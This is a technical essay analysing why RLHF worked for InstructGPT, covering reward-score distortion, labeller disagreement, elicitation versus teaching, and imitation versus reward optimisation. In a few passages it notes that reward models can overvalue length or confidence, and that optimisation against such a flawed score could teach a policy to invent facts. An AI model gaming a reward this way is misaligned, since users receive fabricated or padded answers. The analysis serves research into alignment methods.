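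With a KL constraint, RLHF can do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in k. In the example that proves this, most comparisons involve an answer C that the reference policy almost never writes. The KL constraint keeps the policy from writing C often, so it must mostly choose between A and B, which labellers have rarely compared with each other. The reward model scores A and B mainly by how often each beats C. B is useless to nearly everyone, but a tiny minority loves it and prefers it to C, which is enough to give B a higher score than A. The policy then almost always writes B, although A would satisfy people far more on average.

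This example depends on a large mismatch between the answers labellers compare and those the reference policy writes. InstructGPT's labellers mostly compared answers from SFT models, and its reference policy was a similar model. Gölz and colleagues don't establish how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the reference policy. The exponential result therefore doesn't show that InstructGPT was at risk, though no theorem rules that out. All these bounds are also for the worst-case population, and an ordinary one may lose much less.

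### Doing without the score

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that achieves the best possible distortion, with or without a KL constraint. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. This model can represent cycles, and with enough data its predictions don't depend on which pairs labellers saw, unlike the scores in the 55–45 example.

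To train a policy without scores, Munos and colleagues use a game between two policies, in which the winner is the one whose answer people prefer. They look for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. That policy always writes A in the 55–45 example, and writes each answer a third of the time in the three-way cycle.

Munos and colleagues consider this mixture fairer than what a reward model would produce. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. A slight difference in group sizes gives one answer the highest score, and a policy that maximises the score alone will always write that answer. A KL penalty makes the policy less extreme. If one group has 31.3% of the population and the others 34.3% each, the fitted scores are 0.02, 0 and −0.02. With β at 0.02 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal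 policy writes the three answers 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

Nash learning has a better worst case than the Borda count, but it doesn't do better for every population. In the first case of the satisfaction table, Nash learning would choose A, with an average satisfaction of 0.55, while the Borda count would choose B, with 0.95. In the second case, Nash learning would make the better choice.

Munos and colleagues compared 12 variants of their method with RLHF on summaries, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The judge preferred the best variant's summaries to RLHF's 59.8% of the time, but the worst variant's only 14.8%, and seven of the 12 did worse than RLHF. Munos and colleagues caution against using these results to rank the methods, because the two rely on different learned models and they did not tune each variant separately. Results from a single judge also can't show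 how well a method handles disagreement between people. The comparison with the SFT model is more informative for InstructGPT. The judge preferred RLHF's summaries to the SFT model's 99.0% of the time, and the best Nash variant's 98.2%, so the single score didn't prevent a very large gain on this task.

### Did OpenAI's labellers disagree enough?

Another defence of the single score is that InstructGPT's comparisons came from about 40 screened labellers with shared instructions, not from a divided population. The instructions settled some questions the labellers would otherwise have disagreed on, such as whether to put helpfulness or harmlessness first. In Anthropic's data, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted because different comparisons used different criteria.

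The published figures fit this defence but don't establish it. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That rate would result if they all had the same taste and each made a random error in 16% of comparisons. It would also result if they never made errors but a 16% minority sincerely preferred the other answer in each pair. Random errors would be harmless noise, but sincere disagreement of this kind can distort the score.

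The reward models' nearly equal accuracy on held-out labellers doesn't show that labellers shared the same tastes either. If every group contained the same mixture of tastes, a reward model trained on four groups would predict the fifth group's choices as well as those of the first four, however much the labellers within each group disagreed. There is also little sign that screening produced the agreement, since the unscreened labellers agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened ones did.

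Showing labellers the same pair twice, some weeks apart, would help test whether they disagree because of random error or settled tastes. If the cause is random error, a labeller should agree with her earlier choice about 73% of the time, the rate at which she agrees with a colleague, but if it is settled tastes, she should agree with herself nearly always. If all the labellers also judged the same few hundred pairs, stable camps would show up as groups of people who repeatedly agree with each other. OpenAI's training data can't provide this evidence because most comparisons had only one labeller.

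If there were camps, researchers would still need to find out whether they affected the policy. They could train a separate reward model on each camp's comparisons and another on all the comparisons together, optimise a policy against each reward model, and ask members of every camp to compare the results. The defence would hold if each camp liked the shared policy about as much as its own. The judges should include customers as well as labellers, because 40 labellers who agree with each other may still want something different from what customers want.

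## How much of the result was already in the pretrained model?

The labellers' rankings contained little information. A strict ranking of K answers has K! possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂(K!) bits, or 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 for nine. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both are equally likely. The rankings for all 33,207 prompts therefore hold at most 19 kilobytes if each covered four answers, and 77 kilobytes if each covered nine. Counting ties as possible outcomes raises these limits to 26 and 94 kilobytes. The reward model's 6 billion parameters fill 12 gigabytes at two bytes each.

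Under the assumptions used earlier to analyse how often labellers agreed, one comparison carries only 0.36 to 0.45 bits about which answer labellers generally prefer. The rest of its information reflects individual labellers' errors and tastes.

The calculation leaves out the prompts, which showed the models what customers ask for, and the demonstrations. If GPT-3 needed three bits to encode an average token, the 600,000 tokens of demonstrations would come to about 225 kilobytes, much of it describing incidental choices of wording. OpenAI's instructions to labellers reached the models only through what the labellers wrote and chose, so they don't raise the limit calculated for the rankings, but they are also human work that the figure leaves out. Supervised fine-tuning and PPO also took little compute, together less than 2% as much as GPT-3's pretraining, yet Ouyang and colleagues concluded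 that they did more for users than making the model a hundred times larger.

Figures this small suggest elicitation, which means bringing out behaviour a model could already produce. On this explanation, GPT-3 had learned from pretraining both how to write good answers and roughly what people consider good, and the human data only had to indicate which of the many kinds of continuation it could write were the ones OpenAI wanted.

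### What a few bits can do

A small amount of information can have a large effect if it only has to narrow down a short list of options. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which correct replies include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A single example can show a model which kind of reply the user wants, and the model doesn't need to learn any arithmetic. With the note to the neighbour, GPT-3 similarly had to choose between writing the note and listing more writing exercises.

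Donoway and colleagues also argue that one yes-or-no label can remove much more than one bit of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. A "yes" label then identifies the rule, which removes ten bits of uncertainty. This doesn't raise the limit on what the rankings could teach, however, because a label can't remove more uncertainty on average than the information it contains. In this example, the learner expects a "yes" only once in 1,024 times, and a "no" removes almost no uncertainty, so the average gain is about a hundredth of a bit.

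### Requests the labellers rarely saw

InstructGPT got better at handling requests in other languages and questions about code, though the labellers rarely saw either. OpenAI generally told them to skip items that required expertise they lacked, although they sometimes used a translation service for simple requests. If the labellers had taught the model each skill separately, we would expect it to have improved mainly on the tasks they covered.

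In one of Ouyang and colleagues' examples, a user shows the model a short program for computing binomial coefficients and asks what the list C is for. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. InstructGPT explained in prose that the list stores the coefficients, which is not quite right. But GPT-3 answers this question about half the time and could generally perform such tasks with careful prompting, so the human data seems to have made an existing ability more reliable.

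This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the team chose the prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded on such tasks. InstructGPT also often replied in English to instructions in other languages, so even basic instruction following did not transfer completely.

InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but much more than GPT-3 when the prompt explicitly asked for toxic language. This fits a model that learned both kinds of writing in pretraining and then learned to do what the prompt says. A model that had learned a list of acceptable content would not behave this way.

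Some of InstructGPT's mistakes can also be traced to what the comparisons selected. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer began by saying that nobody could predict this accurately, and only later mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, which they attribute to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. GPT-3 could presumably have produced cautious answers before any human feedback, so the feedback may have elicited the hedging, though OpenAI did not intend it to.

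### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed a strong version of this explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in their 2023 paper on the model LIMA. The hypothesis is that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reviews three kinds of evidence for it.

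Very little data is enough to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues produced a strong instruction-follower with 1,000 examples, less than a twelfth of the number of demonstrations that OpenAI used. Developers also don't need to retrain the whole network. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, often less than 1% of the total. Sometimes no training is necessary. URIAL, a method by Lin and colleagues, gets a pretrained model to follow instructions by putting an explanation of the task and a few examples before the request.

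These results don't transfer directly to InstructGPT. Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Models pretrained on more recent web text may also have been trained on many chatbot conversations, which would make them easier to turn into assistants than GPT-3 was. LIMA's 1,000 examples were demonstrations, so its success shows that most of its ability came from pretraining, but it doesn't show what comparisons add.

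Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, thinks the comparisons add fairly little. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he writes that imitation works nearly as well and that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system compared with the alternatives. A commenter objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The reply was that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational product that anyone could use, and because the public had not noticed how good GPT-3 and its successors already were. Neither side offered measurements. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the supervised model makes it unlikely that the comparisons contributed only negligibly, but Christiano could still be right that the abilities themselves came from elsewhere.

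Critics have also tested the hypothesis directly. Raghavendra and colleagues, and separately Nathan Lambert, reasoned that if the abilities are already present, performance should level off after a few examples, but on many tasks it keeps improving with much more training. Chen and colleagues took "superficial" to mean that retraining the network's output layer would be enough, and found that it was not for reasoning tasks. Whether these results refute the hypothesis depends on what it means for an ability to be present, which Zhou and colleagues did not define precisely.

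### Making the hypothesis measurable

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the question of whether an ability is present with the question of how much information it takes to bring it out. For a task T, a target score δ and a pretrained model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program with the model but would need a very long one without it. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The team built programs that contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples for fine-tuning the model, or the values of added parameters. Code from standard software libraries did not count towards the length.

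Some very short programs had large effects. Without adaptation, none of the pretrained models solved more than 29.6% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A 545-byte program raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, to 72.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, a 499-byte program raised the score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on a 100-point scale. The best scores required far more information, as these results for the 7-billion-parameter version show.

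| Task | Best score, random starting weights | Best score, pretrained weights | Program length for best pretrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 1.1% | 67.6% | 625 kB |
| Following checkable instructions | 26.6% | 68.5% | 3.1 MB |

The same adaptation methods achieved little without pretraining, so the programs cannot have contained the ability themselves. But on instruction-following, the task closest to InstructGPT's, the best result used a program about 40 times the size of all OpenAI's rankings. The comparison is loose, because a shorter program may exist, the test measures exact compliance with constraints such as word limits, and OpenAI's labellers had supplied demonstrations first. Still, the result does not support the idea that a few kilobytes are enough for every task.

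Standard post-training, the further training that developers give a model after pretraining, changed these lengths greatly, and making a program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes then made little difference to the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the strong performance that pretraining makes possible. They also note that the developers had included training data for both tests in the post-training, which may explain part of the effect.

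The critics' results are compatible with this definition, because a task can need a few hundred bytes for a decent score and gigabytes for an excellent one. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, performance on the mathematics problems levelled off only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself. At that size, "superficial" is no longer a fair description. The team deliberately left open how short a program must be, how high the score must be and how many tasks must qualify, so no single experiment can prove the hypothesis false. But researchers can now use the definition to measure how superficial a given improvement is.

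### Telling elicitation from teaching

Donoway and colleagues propose a different measure, which tracks how a model learns during fine-tuning. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it would need to encode the correct label. They then subtract the number of bits that the finished model needs for a new example:

excess description length = Σ ( bits needed for example i before training on it − bits needed per new example after training ).

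Suppose a model needs 6, 3, 2 and 1 bits for four successive labels, and the finished model needs 1 bit for each new label. The excess is 5 + 2 + 1 + 0, or 8 bits. This is how much information the model has absorbed from the training data and can use on new examples. If the labels are random, the expected excess is zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new ones.

Elicitation and teaching should differ in how much the model gains from each added example. If a few examples can show the model which existing ability to use, most of the gain should come early. If the model must learn a task's many parts one by one, the gain per example should rise until the training data has covered most of them. When each example shows one of 100 equally common parts, covering all of them takes 519 random examples on average. InstructGPT's success in languages that were rare in its fine-tuning data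 suggests that it didn't need such coverage for each kind of request, but nobody seems to have published the measurements that would show this.

Fast early learning can also be misleading, because a model quickly picks up the format of the answers, such as starting each with "The answer is", before it gets better at finding them. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. They derive these predictions from simplified models of learning and leave the tests on real language models to a companion paper.

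Another test is to limit how many parameters training can change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) is based on the idea that a model should need fewer changes to bring out a behaviour it already has than to learn an unfamiliar one. The researchers attached a small set of trainable parameters to Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter Google model with a known tendency to express emotional distress, and let training update only a fraction of them. Updating 5% made the model express distress about as strongly as updating all of them. Training it to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in nearly every sentence, required updating at least 25%.

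This test can fail, which makes it more useful than the original hypothesis, but it measures whether a model already tends towards a behaviour, which is narrower than whether the model is capable of it. Gemma can presumably write Greek and can certainly write about birds, but it had no tendency to do either unprompted. GPT-3 could evidently write a note to a neighbour when asked, but its tendency to do so was weak, so by this measure InstructGPT's training might look more like teaching than the word "elicitation" suggests.

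### The reward model's inheritance

The reward model was also a pretrained network, so some of its preferences could have come from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such preferences in ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama language models and four on Google's Gemma. The team asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" in 54 versions, half of them about the worst thing instead, and recorded how each reward model ranked one-word answers. They used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words for agency, such as freedom and success, and words for communion, such as love and friendship.

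Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive questions than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, which means the groups' averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart. The ten answers that a Gemma-based model scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. The averages for a Llama-based model were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

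These ten models differed in their training data as well as their origins, so the team also trained its own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The difference between the two was largest at the start of training and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Larger datasets reduced it further, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The gap between Llama and a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, remained even with that many.

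Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models the reward models were built from. They treated the difference between two models' log-probabilities for a word as a reward, which inverts the formula for the optimal policy. By this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model. Meta and Google had already trained these models to follow instructions, but the purely pretrained versions of two small models showed the same contrast in how they ranked agency and communion words.

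The experiment shows that a reward model's scores depend partly on the pretrained network, which determines them where the comparisons don't. OpenAI found that the starting point hardly mattered, but all its starting points were versions of GPT-3, so the two results are consistent. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the inherited standards are good. It measured leanings on questions without correct answers, mostly through one-word answers, and a preference for freedom over love is not evidence of whether a network can recognise a clear explanation.

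Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GRAM* that ordinary pretraining leaves out the practice in matching answers to prompts that a reward model needs. They first trained a Llama model to write pairs of answers to 400,000 prompts, without telling it which was better, and only then trained it on people's preferences. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it scored 11.0 points higher than a conventional reward model and 5.1 points higher than one that, like theirs, names the better of two answers. Both of those models had trained on the same preference data as theirs. Their model also used a technique that discourages overconfident predictions, so the extra training stage may not account for the whole gain.

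If Wang and colleagues are right, pretraining did not supply everything a good reward model needs, but an extra training stage supplied the rest without using human preferences. The gap may have been small for InstructGPT, because OpenAI's reward model gained no clear advantage from starting with the supervised model, which had been trained to answer prompts.

### Selecting the right behaviour

A language model normally gives some probability, however small, to every possible text, so in one sense every answer is already in the pretrained model. GPT-3 could write the friendly note, the rude one and the list of exercises. To explain InstructGPT's success, we also need to know how likely good answers already were and why noisy comparisons favoured them over the alternatives.

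Best-of-n sampling partly shows how likely the better answers already were. In Dubois and colleagues' replication, sampling 1,024 answers from the supervised model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest achieved more than half of PPO's gain. This did not change the model's parameters, so the model must already have been able to produce the better answers. Picking one answer from 1,024 takes ten bits of information, which the reward model supplied for each new prompt without further human work.

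The comparisons may have favoured good answers because human standards are among the easiest things for a pretrained network to pick out. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested a similar idea in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They gave pretrained models moral claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice, and had the models label each one true or false without any human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a few random labels and searches for a set in which the model can easily predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other.

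All four models tested gave the same labels as people at least 81% of the time on a sample of 2,024 everyday judgements. Models fine-tuned on these labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on human ones. Results on a second benchmark varied with the kind of judgement.

| Model and kind of judgement | Simple prompting | Coherence method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, common-sense morality | 67% | 96% |
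| Llama 3.1 8B, common-sense morality | 65% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B, which outcome is more pleasant | 49% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, which outcome is more pleasant | 52% | 60% |

The models can evidently find the pattern in common-sense morality by themselves, but not the one in judgements about which outcome is better, at least at this size. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the method works only when the concept is already salient to the model. They also report that the method's inventors used it to train a reward model without human labels, then trained an assistant against that reward model. Both benchmarks had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the material in pretraining, which would inflate the results.

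If "a good answer" is a salient concept for a language model, a few thousand comparisons could be enough to identify it, and random errors by labellers would do little harm because they don't consistently favour anything else. But length, confidence and agreement with the user are probably salient too. A reward model could learn any of these as the pattern in the comparisons, and those that overvalued length partly did. Human judgement is therefore still needed to separate good answers from the features that usually accompany them, and comparisons in which the better answer is shorter or less confident are especially useful.

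Researchers could test how much a reward model's preference for quality over length depends on pretraining by training three reward models on the same comparisons, starting from random weights, a briefly pretrained model and a fully pretrained one. They would then test each on pairs in which the shorter answer is better. If this preference comes from pretraining, accuracy on those pairs should rise steeply with more pretraining. If accuracy rises only on ordinary pairs, pretraining has helped the reward model interpret answers but hasn't made it favor quality over length.

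## Why did optimising a reward beat imitating demonstrations?

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model in 73% of cases, even though demonstrations might have been enough to bring out good answers if GPT-3 could already write them. This could be because of what each training objective optimises, whose answers the model trains on, or just the data OpenAI happened to collect for each stage.

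### Different targets

Let p(y) be the probability that a demonstrator writes answer y to some prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the average of −log π(y) over the demonstrations, which splits into two parts:

− Σ p(y) log π(y) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / π(y) ) − Σ p(y) log p(y).

The last sum doesn't depend on the policy, so training minimises the sum before it, which is the forward KL divergence. This divergence becomes very large if the policy almost never writes something that demonstrators often write. A policy trained by imitation therefore has to give some probability to everything in the demonstrations.

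Optimising a reward with a KL penalty, as the earlier derivation showed, minimises

Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) ),

where π* is the reference policy reweighted by the reward. This is a reverse KL divergence, because the average is over the policy's own answers. Leaving out a good answer costs little, but writing one that π* makes very unlikely costs a lot.

To see the effect of the direction alone, give both objectives the same target. Suppose notes to the neighbour vary on a scale of warmth. Half the target's notes are brisk, centred on −3, and half are chatty, centred on 3, each group with a standard deviation of 1. A note near 0 is an awkward mixture. If the policy can only learn a single bell curve, it has two main options:

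| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Notes between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide curve covering both groups | 0.46 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Narrow curve covering one group | 8.31 | 0.69 | 2% |

Forward KL favours the wide curve, which produces awkward notes about eleven times as often as the target does. Reverse KL favours writing one kind of note well.

A large language model is much more flexible than a bell curve and can learn to write both kinds. If it can match its target exactly, the same policy makes both divergences zero, so the direction no longer matters. But imitation and reward optimisation still have different targets. Suppose demonstrators write the friendly note A 60% of the time, the preachy note B 30% and the rude note C 10%. With the earlier scores of 1.8, 0.9 and −0.4, a perfect imitator averages 1.31. Optimising the reward with β = 0.5, starting from a reference policy with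 the same proportions, gives an ideal policy that writes A 92% of the time and averages 1.73.

A model trained to imitate demonstrations copies the demonstrators' weaker answers and incidental habits along with their good answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that, on sentence openings chosen to test for toxicity, the SFT model's continuations were the least toxic but also the least liked by labellers. They suspect that the model wrote very short or degenerate text, and the labellers' demonstrations it learned from were also short.

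Reports on answer diversity fit this account. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that Kirk and colleagues found less diversity in models trained with RLHF than in supervised ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) likewise describes RLHF models' output as skewed towards the likelier answers, and adds that the models' probabilities may become a less reliable measure of how often the models are right.

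But concentration can't explain the whole gain. For the public tests, Ouyang and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token, which removes random variation from its answers. The SFT model still gave far fewer true and informative answers on TruthfulQA than the version trained with PPO alone. Reward optimisation must therefore have changed which answers ranked first, as well as how often the model wrote them.

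On one indirect measure, the SFT model's output was more concentrated than InstructGPT's. The team compared the probabilities each model gave to sentences differing only in a pronoun, such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she". An entropy of one bit means the model gives both sentences the same probability. The SFT model averaged 0.50 bits, the PPO version 0.62 and InstructGPT 0.74. Sixteen passes over a small set of demonstrations may have made the SFT model overconfident, though pronoun probabilities are weak evidence about the variety of its answers.

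### Bad answers as evidence

A labeller who writes a friendly note shows the model one thing to do. She doesn't show it that a list of writing exercises is worse than a preachy note. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

SFT loss = − E[ log π(y | x) ], with y from the demonstrators

RL loss = − E[ A(x, y) · log π(y | x) ], with y from the policy

A is the advantage, which measures how an answer's reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. A bad answer has a negative advantage, so training makes it less probable.

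Suppose the policy chooses among the four notes, and training can adjust a separate raw score for each, where a higher raw score means a higher probability. Training on a demonstration of note A raises A's raw score by 1 − π(A) and lowers every other note's by that note's current probability. Without the KL penalty, reward optimisation changes each note's raw score by π(y) · (r(y) − average reward), where the average reward in this example is 0.71.

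| Note | Probability | Reward | Push from a demonstration of A | Average push from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (friendly and complete) | 0.4 | 1.8 | +0.60 | +0.44 |
| B (polite but preachy) | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.30 | +0.06 |
| C (rude) | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| D (a list of writing exercises) | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.10 | −0.27 |

Training on the demonstration makes bad answers less likely only because it makes everything except A less likely. It lowers B, the second-best note, the most and D, the worst, the least. Optimising the reward lowers D the most and slightly raises B.

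An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that the lack of negative feedback does not explain imitation's disadvantage, although the evidence above seems to show that it does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions with four methods, which differed in where the answers came from and whether training used wrong ones.

| | The model's own answers | Answers from other sources |
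|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

Both methods that used the model's own answers reached higher accuracy while changing the model less. Adding wrong answers made little difference in either column. (Lai and colleagues had credited reinforcement learning's advantage in preserving old skills to negative examples, which this result contradicts.)

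The formula for the reward's push partly explains the result, because the push depends on the difference between a reward and the average reward. Subtracting the same number from every reward can make low rewards negative, but it lowers the average equally, so every push stays the same. Rewarding right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0 therefore moves the policy in the same average direction as rewarding them with 0.5 and −0.5. Wrong answers don't need an explicit penalty because the judge has already rejected them. On this evidence, demonstrations lack any judgement of the answers the model itself tends to give.

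### Training on the model's own answers

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls training "off-policy" when the model learns from answers supplied from outside, and "on-policy" when it learns from its own fresh samples. Off-policy training can show a model behaviour it wouldn't yet produce reliably, while on-policy training improves what it does in the situations its own writing leads to.

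During SFT, a language model learns to continue answers written by labellers, but in use it has to continue its own. If it has a 1% chance of making a bad choice at each token, it has a 68% chance of finishing a 38-token answer without one, and a 41% chance for an 88-token answer. After a bad choice, it has to continue a text unlike any demonstration. PPO trains the model on scores for complete answers it has written, including those that start badly, so training can favour good recoveries. The effect may have been modest for InstructGPT, since most answers were short and GPT-3's pretraining data included plenty of flawed text.

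Sampling from the policy can also limit how much the model changes. Suppose the model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.6. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.75 and 0.25. Of all the policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, 0.92. Demonstrations that contain only the second answer would pull the model to a policy that is no more accurate but has a divergence of 2.30.

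Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest policy of this kind, even without a KL penalty. The proof assumes several regularity conditions and that the set of policies the model can represent is convex, which may not be true of a real network.

Experiments with Qwen on mathematics, chemistry and tool use agree with the theorem. At similar accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while SFT models lost some of theirs, most severely after training on mathematics. A model's KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. A simple curve relating the two explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models and 96% in a small experiment with handwritten digits.

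The digit experiment also shows that imitation does not necessarily make a network forget more. A network had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. The researchers calculated the always-correct policy closest to the original network, then trained the network to imitate labels drawn from that policy. It forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning.

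InstructGPT's results don't follow the same pattern. PPO training on customer prompts alone lowered reading comprehension and translation scores more than SFT had. On QuAC, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the PPO model scored 34.5 out of 100 and the SFT model 45.2. Ouyang and colleagues found that mixing in pretraining text repaired the losses on the two tests they checked, while a KL penalty a hundred times stronger, tried on their smallest model, did not.

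The type of reward may explain the difference. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, training can't raise it on a prompt once every answer is right. InstructGPT's learned score had no maximum, so PPO could keep changing the model to raise it. Whatever the cause, preserving old skills better can't explain why labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model. PPO alone preserved those skills less well than SFT, and labellers liked its answers about as much as InstructGPT's.

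### Facts the model does not know

Another explanation is that imitation can teach a model to invent facts. John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's authors, gave this explanation in a 2023 lecture, and Yoav Goldberg set it out in a note the same year. Suppose a customer asks who founded a small museum, and a labeller looks up the name and writes it as the answer. If GPT-3 learned the name in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to use what it knows. If it didn't, the demonstration still teaches it to state a name confidently, and it may make one up when asked about another museum it doesn't know.

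The labeller can't solve this by sometimes writing "I don't know", because she can't tell which facts GPT-3 has learned. If she writes it in place of a name GPT-3 has learned, she trains the model not to give that name.

A reward can adapt to what the model knows because it applies to the model's own attempts. Suppose a right answer scores 2, a wrong one −3 and an admission of ignorance 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, on average. This is better than admitting ignorance only if p is above 60%. If the model has some internal indication of how reliable its guess is, training can teach it to answer above that level and decline below it.

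The argument depends on the reward model detecting wrong answers. InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy, so it may have lacked facts that the policy had learned. If the reward model gives every confidently stated name a score of 1, whether or not it is correct, guessing always scores higher than declining to answer, and optimisation will teach the policy to make up names.

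TruthfulQA is a partial test, because Ouyang and colleagues ran it with and without the instruction to decline unless certain. The table shows results for the largest models, with every answer not marked true counted as false.

| Model | False, ordinary prompt | False, told to decline if unsure | True and informative, told to decline if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.6% | 56.2% | 24.2% |
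| SFT | 48.5% | 14.8% | 20.6% |
| PPO | 24.5% | 5.6% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT | 28.8% | 39.0% | 31.5% |

The SFT model gave fewer false answers than GPT-3 with either prompt, which suggests that imitation had not mainly taught GPT-3 to make things up. When told to decline if unsure, the SFT model mostly gave true but uninformative answers. Reward optimisation did not reliably make the model more cautious. With the same prompt, InstructGPT gave more than twice as many false answers as the SFT model, although the PPO version without pretraining text gave the fewest of all.

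These questions are about popular myths rather than the obscure facts the argument concerns, and a model may repeat a myth that it learned very well. InstructGPT also made up information less often in tasks such as summarising, but that doesn't test the argument either, because the prompt contains the facts those tasks require. The knowledge-mismatch account is still a plausible description of what demonstrations can do, but InstructGPT's published results give it little direct support.

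### Quality by degrees

Whether comparisons teach more than good examples also depends on the task. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compares two models trained on the same pairs of texts. One learned to imitate the better text in each pair. The other, a preference model, learned to score the better text higher, using the same loss as InstructGPT's reward model. The researchers then measured how often each model picked the better of two new texts, using the imitator's average log-probability per token as its score.

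The preference model did much better than imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as ranking summaries, judging which of two situations was more pleasant and choosing the most sensible continuation of a story. Its lead on these tasks often grew with model size. The two methods were about equal on tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as recognising code that passes its tests.

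The paper's explanation is that when quality varies continuously, a model that imitates examples must either train on only the very best, which leaves little data, or learn to reproduce many mediocre ones. A preference model can learn from a mediocre text by comparing it with both worse and better texts, which helps the model score it in the middle of the range.

Most of InstructGPT's prompts asked for writing or brainstorming, where one answer can be better than another without either being correct. This result therefore suggests that comparisons were particularly useful for the work OpenAI's customers wanted. Both methods used the same pairs, so extra labelling can't explain the difference. But the experiment tested whether models could recognise good texts, not whether they could write them. The methods may also have done equally well on code partly because those models started out strong,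 having already trained on a lot of Python.

### A proof that scores can beat demonstrations

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that learning from scores can do better than every method of imitation. In their setting, an imitator receives n correct solutions from an expert. The other learner sees no expert solutions. It writes n solutions itself, receives a score for each, and uses the scored solutions to train a verifier, a network that predicts scores, as a reward model does.

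A solution can be up to H tokens long and earns a point for each token from the moment it reaches the correct answer. With H = 400, a solution that gets there at token 101 earns 300 points, and one that never gets there earns none. The expert's solutions are all correct, but some take much longer than others.

The proof shows that, in the hardest cases, any imitator falls short of the best expert by order H/√n, while the learner with scores falls short by at most order H/n. If H and n are both 400, these gaps are 20 points and 1 point, ignoring constants.

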